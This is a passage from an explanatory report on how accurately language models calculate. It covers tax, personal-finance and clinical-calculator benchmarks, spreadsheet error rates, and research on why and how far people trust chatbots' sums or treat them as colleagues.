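Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what a company would have to charge if it paid for its system's mistakes. They counted $270 for each unanswered case, which is the average cost of filing a US return, plus any overpaid tax and a 20% penalty on large underpayments. GPT-5 would cost $299 per return on its own and $15.78 with the translated law. Five unanswered cases account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so the nine wrong answers add only $2.28 per return. That is partly because the formula includes no penalty for underpayments of up to $5,000,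 so the low price doesn't mean that the nine wrong answers were close to the correct amounts.

The method requires someone to translate the law by hand and update the translation when the law changes. Projects in France and Canada have done this for parts of those countries' rules, and US companies build similar logic into their tax software.

### Answers that leave something out

Personal finance questions often can't be answered with a single figure. Saturn, a British company, tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages, debt and inheritance tax, asking each question five times, and published the results in *Artificial Authority* (September 2026). *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still in service gave acceptable answers 43% of the time on average. The best, Claude Opus 5 with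 reasoning, did so 61% of the time.

Under Saturn's marking, an answer failed if it lacked any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. Missing figures, limits or deadlines caused 18.4% of the failures, and other omissions caused 37.1%. Invented rules caused 6.1%, and outdated guidance caused 2.3%.

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. If Saturn had passed those answers, the average score would have been about 75% instead of 43%. That score would overstate the quality of the advice, since a saver who never hears about a deadline can lose as much as one who hears the wrong date. Still, the headline figure of 57% "mistakes" doesn't mean that more than half of the answers contained a false statement.

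The four kinds of failure that Randall lists add up to about 64%, so arithmetic slips can account for at most 36%, and other errors presumably make up part of that. The easiest questions are stronger evidence, because the models failed on 46% of them even though they required no calculation. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, the average failure rate was 88%, and some models failed 99% of the time.

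Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as right ones, so readers had little to help them tell the two apart.

Saturn has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for customers. The company also chose the questions and the strict marking rule, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

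### Formulas, patient notes and clinical calculators

Doctors use clinical calculators, which are formulas or scoring rules that turn facts about a patient into a number, such as an estimate of kidney function. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 55 of them. The model has to read a patient note, recall the formula, find the values and do the calculation. GPT-4, the best model in the original study, got 50.9% right after seeing one worked example. Without an example, more than half of the models' errors came from getting the formula or scoring rule wrong.

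Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the rules for the relevant calculator into the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. From this and a comparison with a stronger model, Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that errors in recalling formulas lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, imprecise arithmetic by 5 to 13, and misreading the patient notes by 3 to 5.

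By that estimate, arithmetic caused between a tenth and about a quarter of GLM-4.6V's errors. The figure may be too low, because GLM-4.6V could run Python and may have used it for some of the sums, which would hide arithmetic slips. It may also be too high, because the stronger model had search and other tools as well, so some of its advantage may have come from better reading.

Scores on this benchmark can also hide mistakes, because for many formulas it accepts any answer within 5% of the correct one. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) marked the formula, the values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately and required all four to be right. Under this marking, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

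In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested purpose-built calculators on a corrected version of the benchmark. For each of the 55 calculators, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules, wrote a program and revised it after trying it on eight examples. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read the patient notes and supplied the values. The table compares this system with Qwen3-8B alone and with another group's result for a model that wrote its own Python code.

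| Set-up | Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, after training on the task | Qwen3-8B | 30.5% |
| Code interpreter | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.8% |
| Purpose-built calculators | Qwen3-8B, with programs by GPT-5.5 | 13.3% |

The last two rows suggest that a small model with good calculators can perform about as well as a much larger one. They don't show that purpose-built calculators are better, because the gap is too small and the rows are for different models.

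Exact arithmetic explains only part of the improvement. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory, without looking up the rules or testing its code, the system got 26.7% of the answers wrong, about four percentage points fewer than Qwen3-8B alone. Looking up the rules and repairing the programs halved that error rate.

An earlier experiment by Goodell and colleagues, reviewed in Ahn's *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026), found a larger benefit. Calculators made for each task cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based system and from 88% to 16% for a Llama-based one. The calculators also did better than a code interpreter alone. The tasks came from a different test, so these rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

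Zhong and colleagues examined all 146 wrong answers from their best system. In 80 cases, the small model took at least one wrong value from the note. For example, one patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the model recorded no cholesterol problem, so the patient's heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. In the other 66 cases, the model read the note correctly, and the errors came from later faults such as wrong rounding rules, mishandled dates and bugs in the programs. One program searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. None of the 146 errors came from a language model's own arithmetic, because the programs did all of it.

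### How often do people get it wrong?

None of these tax benchmarks reports a score for accountants working under the same conditions, so a model's 64% can't be compared directly with a human score. In medicine, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) made a small comparison in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, asking two people and several models which clinical calculator suited a given case. On 100 questions, the people averaged 79.5% and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0%. The margins of error overlap slightly, and o1 is now an old model.

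For everyday office work, the better comparison is with spreadsheets. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii reviewed audits of working spreadsheets, which found errors in nearly nine in ten files. Panko concluded that even carefully built spreadsheets have mistakes in 1% or more of their formula cells. If the rate were exactly 1% and mistakes were independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. The software does the arithmetic correctly, but people enter the wrong formula or refer to the wrong cells.

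Such audits count small errors as well as large ones, and they measure whole files, whereas most tests of language models measure single answers. The two error rates therefore can't be compared directly. But a person with a spreadsheet can make the same kinds of mistake as a model with a calculator.

Specialists' programs have similar faults. Krohn-Grimberghe checked the 55 calculators that supplied the "correct" answers for MedCalc-Bench and found more than 20 errors. One program contained the misspelling "liver_diease", so it gave no points for liver disease to patients who had it.

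## Why do people expect a language model to calculate like a computer?

Boykis suggests that one reason people bring sums to language models is that the first computers were machines for counting. She traces the history of counting from the Roman administrators and slaves who kept household accounts by hand to revolutionary France, where the government hired "human computers" to draw up huge tables of logarithms. The French never finished the tables, but the project inspired Charles Babbage to work on calculating machines. UNIVAC, one of the first modern computers, counted the population for the US Census Bureau. People started using computers mostly for writing and searching only recently, so Boykis finds it natural that they try new software on calculations.

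Her other reason, that arithmetic is a convenient test of whether models can reason, explains what researchers do but not why someone would paste a column of expenses into ChatGPT. Habit may explain why people ask for a total, but they could still doubt the one they get.

### The same kind of box

Boykis explains why a wrong total surprises people with Jakob's law, a rule of thumb named after the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen. In her wording, "people expect the same kind of output from the same kind of interface". Any calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2, whoever made it, but language models can give different answers to the same sum. Boykis calls this a disastrous violation of the law.

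A chat window looks more like a messaging app than a calculator, though. Replies in a messaging app come from a person, so by Jakob's law people should expect a chatbot to be about as accurate as a friend. But a chat window also resembles a search box, and Google has long used a built-in calculator to answer sums typed into its search box. Someone used to typing 4,638 + 5,367 there and getting 10,005 has a good reason to expect the same from ChatGPT. It isn't clear from the law alone which resemblance matters more, and Boykis offers no experiment that settles it.

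### What people say they believe

Omni Calculator's *1 in 3 Americans Received Wrong Calculation Results Using AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,014 US adults. Of these, 62% used AI for calculations, and 38% used it more often than any other tool, just ahead of the 37% who mostly used an ordinary calculator. Yet only 21% trusted AI "completely", which the survey defined as 90% to 100%. Another 46% chose 60% to 90%. The company describes the remaining 34% as trusting AI only slightly or not at all, but in its table, 20% are in a middle band and 14% are below that.

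People expect a calculator to be right practically every time, so at most about a fifth of these adults consider AI as reliable as one. Many of the others must use it for sums without believing it works like a calculator. Some want the steps explained, a reason given by 54% of the youngest adults who use AI, compared with 14% of people aged 62 to 79. Omni Calculator makes online calculators, so it has an interest in showing that AI gets sums wrong. The 35% who reported wrong results could also report only the mistakes they had noticed.

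In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) measured such beliefs more directly, giving participants small payments for accurate predictions. In December 2023, 911 people looked at multiple-choice questions from school maths tests and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants put the chance at exactly 100% in 43% of predictions about ChatGPT, but in only 14% of predictions about a person.

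Only 3% of participants trusted ChatGPT as people trust a calculator, giving it 100% on every question. Their average prediction was 80%, close to the 82% that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, scored. But they misjudged which questions it would get right. They expected about 90% on the questions that people find easiest and about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT did about equally well on both. As questions got harder for humans, participants' expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their expectations of a person. They seem to have seen ChatGPT as something between a calculator and a person, a machine that would still struggle where people struggle.

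### Trust in machines

In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim define the machine heuristic as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. They had 160 people book a flight through a human or machine chat agent, then asked whether they would give the agent their credit card details. People were more willing to give them to the machine agent. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the difference was much larger among those who strongly believed that machines are superior, and absent among those who didn't.

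This experiment was about privacy, and someone can trust a machine not to steal a card number without trusting it to add. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a study of content moderation that Sundar co-wrote, is more relevant to arithmetic because it separates two beliefs. The "positive" version of the heuristic is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, and the "negative" version is the belief that they can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. A sum requires precision and no nuance, so both versions favour giving it to a machine. Both describe a pocket calculator well but are a poor guide to a language model, which can write a tactful letter and still make an arithmetic error in it.

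A related idea is the "perfect automation schema", which *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides into high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, in which a system either works or doesn't. Researchers proposed that people who think this way lose more trust when they see an automated system make a mistake. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* describes early studies that supported this idea and more recent ones that contradicted it.

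Research is also divided on how people react to errors in general. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes that they would have forgiven in a human adviser, and others in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement. Much of that work used older tools that gave a single recommendation, so Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment with generative AI.

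In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each correct diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. From one error to five, the value fell by about 20 cents but bids fell by only 6, so trust in the tool did not collapse. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids only slightly more than errors on hard ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

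However, everyone in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues saw at least one error, so it could not measure the effect of the first mistake. That mistake should cause the largest loss of trust if people start out expecting perfection. The experiment also used diagrams, where a missing arrow is easy to spot. People may not notice a wrong total, and then they have no reason to trust the tool less.

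### A grandmother aged 114

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested how often people notice a wrong result from a calculator. They gave students an on-screen calculator and some simple problems, such as finding the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. They programmed the calculator to show some students wrong answers to certain problems. They counted a student as suspicious of an answer if the student typed the calculation in again or entered the correct answer instead of the calculator's.

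In the first study, the calculator added 15% to two of six answers. In the second, it added 120% to the same two. It also gave a negative answer that should have been positive and a product that was wrongly larger than either of the numbers multiplied. The percentages below for each problem cover only students who used the calculator on it.

| Calculation | Correct answer | Answer shown | Students who were suspicious |
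|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 (first study) | 52 | 60 | 21% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (first study) | 563.83 | 648 | 7% |
| 1,994 − 1,942 (second study) | 52 | 114 | 61% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 (second study) | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% |
| −9 × −7 (second study) | 63 | −63 | 58% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (second study) | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% |

Only four of the 120 students with the rigged calculator in the first study mentioned any suspicion at the end. In the second, 39% did. Students with better number skills were more likely to notice the false answers but used the calculator just as often. Once the errors were large, students who read about a grandmother were more likely to object to 114 than those who saw only a subtraction. In a third study, the researchers offered high scorers the chance of a $5 gift card. The students did better on the maths questions but were no more suspicious of the calculator.

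It would be unfair to call these students gullible. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* points out that they had nothing at stake, and that people can't stop to decide whether to trust every tool they use. Real calculators almost never give wrong answers to correctly typed sums, so checking every result would waste effort. The risk is that people will also trust a language model's calculations without checking them.

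### The same test with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a very similar study with a language model. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one classic example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

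Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% among people who had the chatbot and 65% among those who didn't.

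The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it includes the puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave distinguishes this behaviour from using a calculator. He says that a calculator takes over one specific task while the person still directs the reasoning, whereas people who "surrender" to AI adopt its decision as their own. The students who accepted 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9 seem to blur this distinction, because they decided what to calculate but most of them did not use their own reasoning to check the result.

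Rewards also had different effects in the two sets of experiments. The gift card did not make students more suspicious of the calculator, but Shaw and Nave's participants overruled the chatbot's wrong answers more often when they earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The feedback may explain the difference, since it showed participants that the chatbot could be wrong. People who ask a chatbot for a total outside the laboratory seldom get such feedback.

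Neither experiment shows that people trust a language model because they take it for a computer. Shaw and Nave's participants may have seen the chatbot as an expert, or may have just wanted to finish. A very small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), suggests that people don't need to be able to check an answer to trust it. Its participants, about 20 for each problem, mostly believed the answers they had reached with ChatGPT's help, but fewer could prove them correct.

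### Judging one answer by another

People also form expectations from what they have seen a model do. After seeing it answer one question, they update their belief that it will answer a different question correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people update this belief the "human generalization function". If people are confident enough that the model will answer the new question correctly, they use it for that question.

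A model's success in practice therefore depends on which questions people give it:

success in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of the model's work made up of question x. An ordinary benchmark fixes those shares in advance. In real use, the shares depend on the model, because people choose the questions after seeing what it can do.

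A better model can therefore produce worse results. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose that people use the first model only for arithmetic, but conclude from the second's success with multivariable calculus that it can do any maths. If they then give the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets only two-thirds of them right, while the first model gets all of its questions right.

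To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that were likely to do so. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* reports that participants were quite good at judging from one answer whether another would be correct when the answers came from a person, but much worse when they came from a language model.

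The researchers then trained a small language model on these judgements to predict people's beliefs, and compared the predictions with the real answers of eight models. They scored each case as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the predicted belief that the answer is right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A cautious user has a high α. With α = 1, the user relies on a model when it seems at least 50% likely to be right, and with α = 99, only when it seems at least 99% likely. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at 99%, 0.379.

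This reversal is the paper's best-known result, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and GPT-4 still ranked first at 90%. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model's wrong answers. GPT-4's score means that people would have given its wrong answers slightly more than a 60% chance of being right, only a point or two more than for the weakest model. Vafa and colleagues also scaled the scores in a way that gives a model little credit at this threshold for making fewer mistakes. Their result shows that people are no better at spotting a stronger model's failures, but it is weak evidence that a cautious person would have been better off with a weaker model.

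### From a hard proof to a long sum

Suppose that someone watches a model prove a difficult theorem and then asks it to add up a long list of amounts. In the notation above, the proof is x′ and the sum is x. One of Vafa and colleagues' examples is very similar. After people saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity, the share of extra income that households spend, they became more confident that it could solve

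((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The answer is −3, and Llama-2 70B, a leading open model of 2023, got the economics right and this wrong.

Other experiments also suggest that the proof would raise people's confidence in the sum. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found, in an experiment with 240 people, that trust carries over between tasks as different as checking grammar and planning a trip. For every ten points more confident people were at the end of one task, they began the next three or four points more confident. At that rate, someone whose confidence rose by 30 points during the proof would start the sum about ten points more confident. Neither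 study tested arithmetic after a proof, so that figure is only a rough guide.

This confidence can come from thinking of the model as a computer, for which addition should be the easiest task, or as a mathematician, who can surely add if they can prove a theorem. A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux suggests that the comparison with a person accounts for some of the error. They had 117 people choose 60 times whether to give a maths question to a human or an AI, and told them after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard questions right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for the hard questions.

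Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a plain "black box". In the first group, 34% ended up giving the AI the easy questions as well, compared with 15% in the second. People who saw fewer human features were less inclined to assume that success on hard questions meant success on easy ones.

Mohsenvand's tests showed that, by late 2026, the person would usually be right to trust the sum if one of the leading models had worked through it step by step. But the person may be generalising from one process to another. The proof may have come from a system that reasoned for a long time and used a proof checker, while the total may come from a model that answers at once. In the formula, f has changed between the two questions, and the person may have no way of knowing.

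### When the expectation is reasonable

A language model runs on a computer, which calculates very well and does billions of multiplications and additions to produce each token. People can reasonably think that a machine that does so much arithmetic could add up ten invoices. But they are mistaken to assume that it must be doing so, because none of those operations need be the addition they asked for.

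The same chatbot can do what people expect when it has a calculator or code interpreter, as GPT-5.5 did on Wu and colleagues' multiplication and squaring problems. Anthis and colleagues observe that people rely on calculators without hesitation, even though calculators are nothing like humans, because calculators behave as people expect. People could trust a chatbot in the same way for plain sums if its software always sent them to a calculator and displayed the result directly.

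## Why do people treat a language model as a colleague, and does it help?

Many people are more polite to a chatbot than to a calculator. Some apologise to it, as Moore (2026) reported in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*. The BBC's *Do you have to be polite to AI* cites a 2025 survey with the same 70% figure. Most of the polite users in that survey said it was the right thing to do, while 12% said they were protecting themselves in case of a robot uprising.

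Politeness alone doesn't show that people see a language model as a colleague. More than half of Americans said "please" to their smart speakers in 2019, according to another survey cited by the BBC, but probably few of them thought of the speaker as a colleague. Treating a model as a colleague means giving it a task with some background, letting it fill in the details and then checking its work. The best-known argument for doing this comes from Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

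### Mollick's argument

Mollick made the argument when GPT-4 was the leading model. It has four premises:

1. People want software to do the same thing every time. Nobody would accept a bank's program that mostly worked but sometimes took customers' money. A language model may solve the same problem in different ways, and it sometimes invents an answer.
2. People want to know what software does and why. Researchers can't fully explain how a model reaches an answer, and a model that has to explain itself makes up a plausible story.
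3. Software comes with instructions. Nobody has a manual for language models, so people learn by experimenting, and their lessons soon go out of date.
4. Language models do well at work that suits people, such as writing, analysis and programming. They do badly at work that suits machines, such as repeating a process exactly or doing maths without a calculator.

Mollick concludes that people will misjudge a model if they treat it as software and get better results if they treat it as a person. He does not think current models are sentient. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online business journal, quotes him as saying that this approach gets people "90% of the way there". He also calls it a trap, because the user has to keep in mind that the "person" is a software process. In an article from Microsoft, he compares the model to an intern, who needs background, clear limits and comments on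 each draft. Unlike an intern, it never gets discouraged, so a user can ask for fifty slogans.

The second premise has held up best. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the method taught at school instead of the two routes that researchers traced. The third needs some qualification, since Anthropic and OpenAI now publish detailed guides to their models' settings, such as thinking levels, though these guides don't list the questions that a model will get wrong.

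The fourth premise has changed most. By late 2026, the leading models could multiply two 20-digit numbers without a tool if they reasoned first. That weakens the case against treating them as computers, but it doesn't make them more like interns, because few interns could do the same.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a system can be poor software without being much like a person. Mollick adds that models learned from human writing and are good at human tasks. This is a reasonable basis for asking a model to draft an email, but a weak one for asking it to add up expenses. On Mollick's own account, a model without a tool is likely to disappoint at exact calculation.

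He also recommends using AI for everything to find out what it does well. This works if the user can tell when an answer is bad. Any reader can spot a clumsy email, but a wrong total can look just like a right one, so someone could use a model for months and learn very little about its arithmetic.

### Automating and delegating

*With AI, are we automating?*, an essay by someone who programs with language models, distinguishes automating from delegating by what happens after the user gives an instruction. People automate with tools, which can run unattended until something breaks. When they delegate to other people, they expect them to fill in gaps, ask questions and sometimes do the job differently than they would have done it themselves, and they have to look at the result.

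According to the essay, people who use language models believe they are automating when they are delegating. They expect to set up a model once and forget about it, which makes even a 5% failure rate unmanageable. If an office processed 1,000 invoices a month this way, 50 would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

One objection is that models do plenty of routine work, such as tagging, summarising and translating. The essay replies that these jobs only look mechanical, because otherwise ordinary programs would have taken them over long ago. This is a good answer for translation. But addition is mechanical by the same test, since ordinary programs have done it for decades, so the essay's reason for delegating to a language model doesn't apply to it.

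Sums are also awkward to delegate because checking one fully means doing it again. A letter that would take someone half an hour to write takes them only a minute to read, but to check the total of ten invoices they have to add up the invoices. Once they have done that in a spreadsheet, they no longer need the model's total. A rough estimate is quicker and would expose a shifted operand, but it would miss many close-carry errors.

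Some calculations are much easier to check than to do. If a model answers that an amount growing at 30% a year doubles in 2.64 years, a user with a calculator can work out 1.3^2.64 and see that it is very close to 2. The user doesn't need to know how to use logarithms. Delegating makes more sense for problems like this, although the check doesn't show whether the answer should be left at 2.64 years or rounded up to three.

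### The case for calling it a tool

In the BBC article, the technology journalist Thomas Germain gives the opposite advice from Mollick. Companies design chatbots to behave like people, he writes, but they are mimics, and anyone who wants better answers should treat AI as a tool. He then offers five tips:

- Ask for three or five options instead of one.
- Give examples, such as ten old emails whose style the model should copy.
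- Have the model ask questions, one at a time, before it starts.
- Be careful about giving it a role to play.
- Don't reveal which answer you would prefer.

*With AI, are we automating?* objects that nobody gives such advice about a tool, including the advice to invite questions. Most of the tips would fit just as well in a guide to briefing a new employee, so Germain's readers would be treating the model more like a person. The essay criticizes the article for leaving out what a manager would expect next, that the work may depart from the instructions, need correcting and vary between attempts.

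The tip about roles matters most for questions that have one right answer. The Microsoft article suggests giving the model a role at the start of a conversation, such as a coding tutor or a social media manager. People used to think that a model would do better at maths if told it was a maths professor. Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who helped to popularise such techniques, told the BBC that role-playing can make models less accurate on factual questions. Rick Battle, an engineer at the technology company Broadcom, called role-playing potentially dangerous because it encourages a model to rely on what it learned in training. Both points are reasons to avoid role-playing when asking for a tax figure, because the model should look up the current rate. Role-playing still works for open-ended tasks, such as practising for a job interview.

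Battle also co-wrote a 2024 study in which compliments and encouragement made no consistent difference to accuracy, but models got better at basic maths when prompted to act as if they were on *Star Trek*. Comparing a model to a computer or a colleague would not have predicted this, because a calculator doesn't respond to encouragement and an accountant doesn't add more accurately when playing a role. Battle thinks newer models are much less sensitive to such wording.

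The evidence on politeness is just as mixed. The BBC describes one study in which polite requests got better answers and a smaller test in which an older version of ChatGPT was more accurate after insults. Microsoft recommends saying "please", arguing that a model predicts plausible text and so tends to match the tone and detail of a request. IBTimes UK's *'You Should Be Nice to AI'* (2026) reports expert advice that clear goals and constructive feedback matter more than politeness for AI agents, which carry out longer tasks. All these advisers recommend clear instructions, whichever comparison they prefer.

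Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues more thoroughly against treating computers as "teammates". He wants designers to build powerful tools that stay under human control. He thinks designers who imitate a human partner neglect the things that computers do better than people, such as running complex algorithms and searching huge databases. One of his examples of good design is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure but leaves the photographer to frame the picture and decide when to take it. For sums, a chatbot might similarly show the numbers, the formula and the program's output in a panel where the user could change any of them.

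Shneiderman and Mollick disagree less than they seem to. Shneiderman writes about what companies should build, while Mollick advises people who have to work with existing products. Someone could reasonably brief today's chatbot like an intern and still wish it showed its calculations like a spreadsheet.

### How companies describe the job

AI companies have themselves compared their models to employees. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude to treat instructions from a business that builds on it much like those of a fairly trusted employer. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document from May 2024, compared the assistant to a talented and honest employee. When someone used ChatGPT, that person was the employee's manager. When another company built a product on the model, the developer was the manager and had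 assigned the employee to help with a project led by the user. OpenAI called the comparison imperfect.

Both documents use the comparison to explain whose instructions the model should follow and when it should refuse. This use is sensible because employees, unlike calculators, face similar conflicts, but a user can't tell from the comparison whether the model can add.

Some critics want chatbots to drop the human manner altogether. In *How to dehumanize AI chatbots*, Elgan (2026) advises users to tell them to stop presenting themselves as people. He cites a 2024 survey in which 17% of US adults believed sentient AI already existed and another 38% weren't sure. His main worries are delusion and emotional dependence, but a human manner can also affect judgements about arithmetic. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who saw an AI with a name and a typing effect were more likely to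 overuse it for easy maths questions.

### Three ways to predict what a machine will do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" people can take to predict how something will behave. In the physical stance, they use its physical makeup and the laws of nature. For example, an engineer could predict a calculator's output by tracing the current through its circuits, and this method would work even if a circuit had failed.

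The design stance is much quicker. People assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, so they press 2, +, 2 and = on a calculator and expect 4 without thinking about the circuits. This works until the device breaks or someone uses it for something it wasn't built to do.

People who take the intentional stance treat a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and goals. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. Its opponent can't trace the program's calculations during a game, but can assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, and so expect it to make a good move. The prediction can succeed whether or not the computer really wants anything.

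A person who treats a language model as a tool takes the design stance, and one who treats it as a colleague takes the intentional stance. Both would predict the same answer to 4,638 + 5,367, because a tool for answering questions should give 10,005, and so should a willing colleague who can add. If a weak model answers 9,995 but gets 4,638 + 2,120 right, neither stance explains the difference. The explanation is that the model writes from left to right, and three columns in the first sum add up to 9 and carry only because the column to their right does, while the second sum has no carries. Understanding a model's mistakes takes something nearer to the physical stance, which few users have the time or knowledge to adopt.

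### What a five-minute video can change

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned the three stances into short videos and tested how each affected people's beliefs. The "machine" video took the physical stance and explained how a model predicts the next word, with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." The "tool" video took the design stance, listed uses and gave some tips. The "companion" video took the intentional stance and presented models as social partners, comparing a conversation with one to a talk with a close friend. All three had the same narrator and shared most of their introduction and conclusion, but the first two showed the model as a box and the third showed it as a robot.

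In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI. Each watched one of the videos or none, then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The scale ran from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on how people's ratings correlated.

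| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video made people see a little more of a mind in the model, raising every rating in the table except the one for physiological capacities, such as getting hungry. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own. Even so, their average rating for emotional capacities was close to the bottom of the scale.

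Seeing more of a mind in language models didn't go with trusting their results more. Average trust in the results was 4.77 among people who had watched the tool video and 4.31 among those who had watched the companion video, with the other two groups in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, compared with 4.70 without a video). The tool video included tips on using models, which may account for some of its effect.

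One of the 40 capacities was "doing computations". A chart in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues on the same participants, ranks it first of the twelve items in its group among people who saw no video. Ranking first is not very informative here, because most of the other items were emotions and moral abilities, such as feeling embarrassed and telling right from wrong.

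The average rating for five cognitive capacities (computing, reasoning, knowing, remembering and having intelligence) is a better clue. It was 5.58 in November 2024 and 5.22 in a new sample in August 2025. People evidently thought models were good at these things, though we can't tell from the average whether they rated models' computing as highly as they would have rated a calculator's.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found no such effect among 529 people. Whether a news story described a model in human or computational terms made no difference to their beliefs about its mental capacities. The companion video probably humanized the model much more than the news story did, since few news stories compare a chatbot to a close friend. Everyday differences in wording may therefore matter less than the Princeton results suggest.

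### Does the comparison change what people accept?

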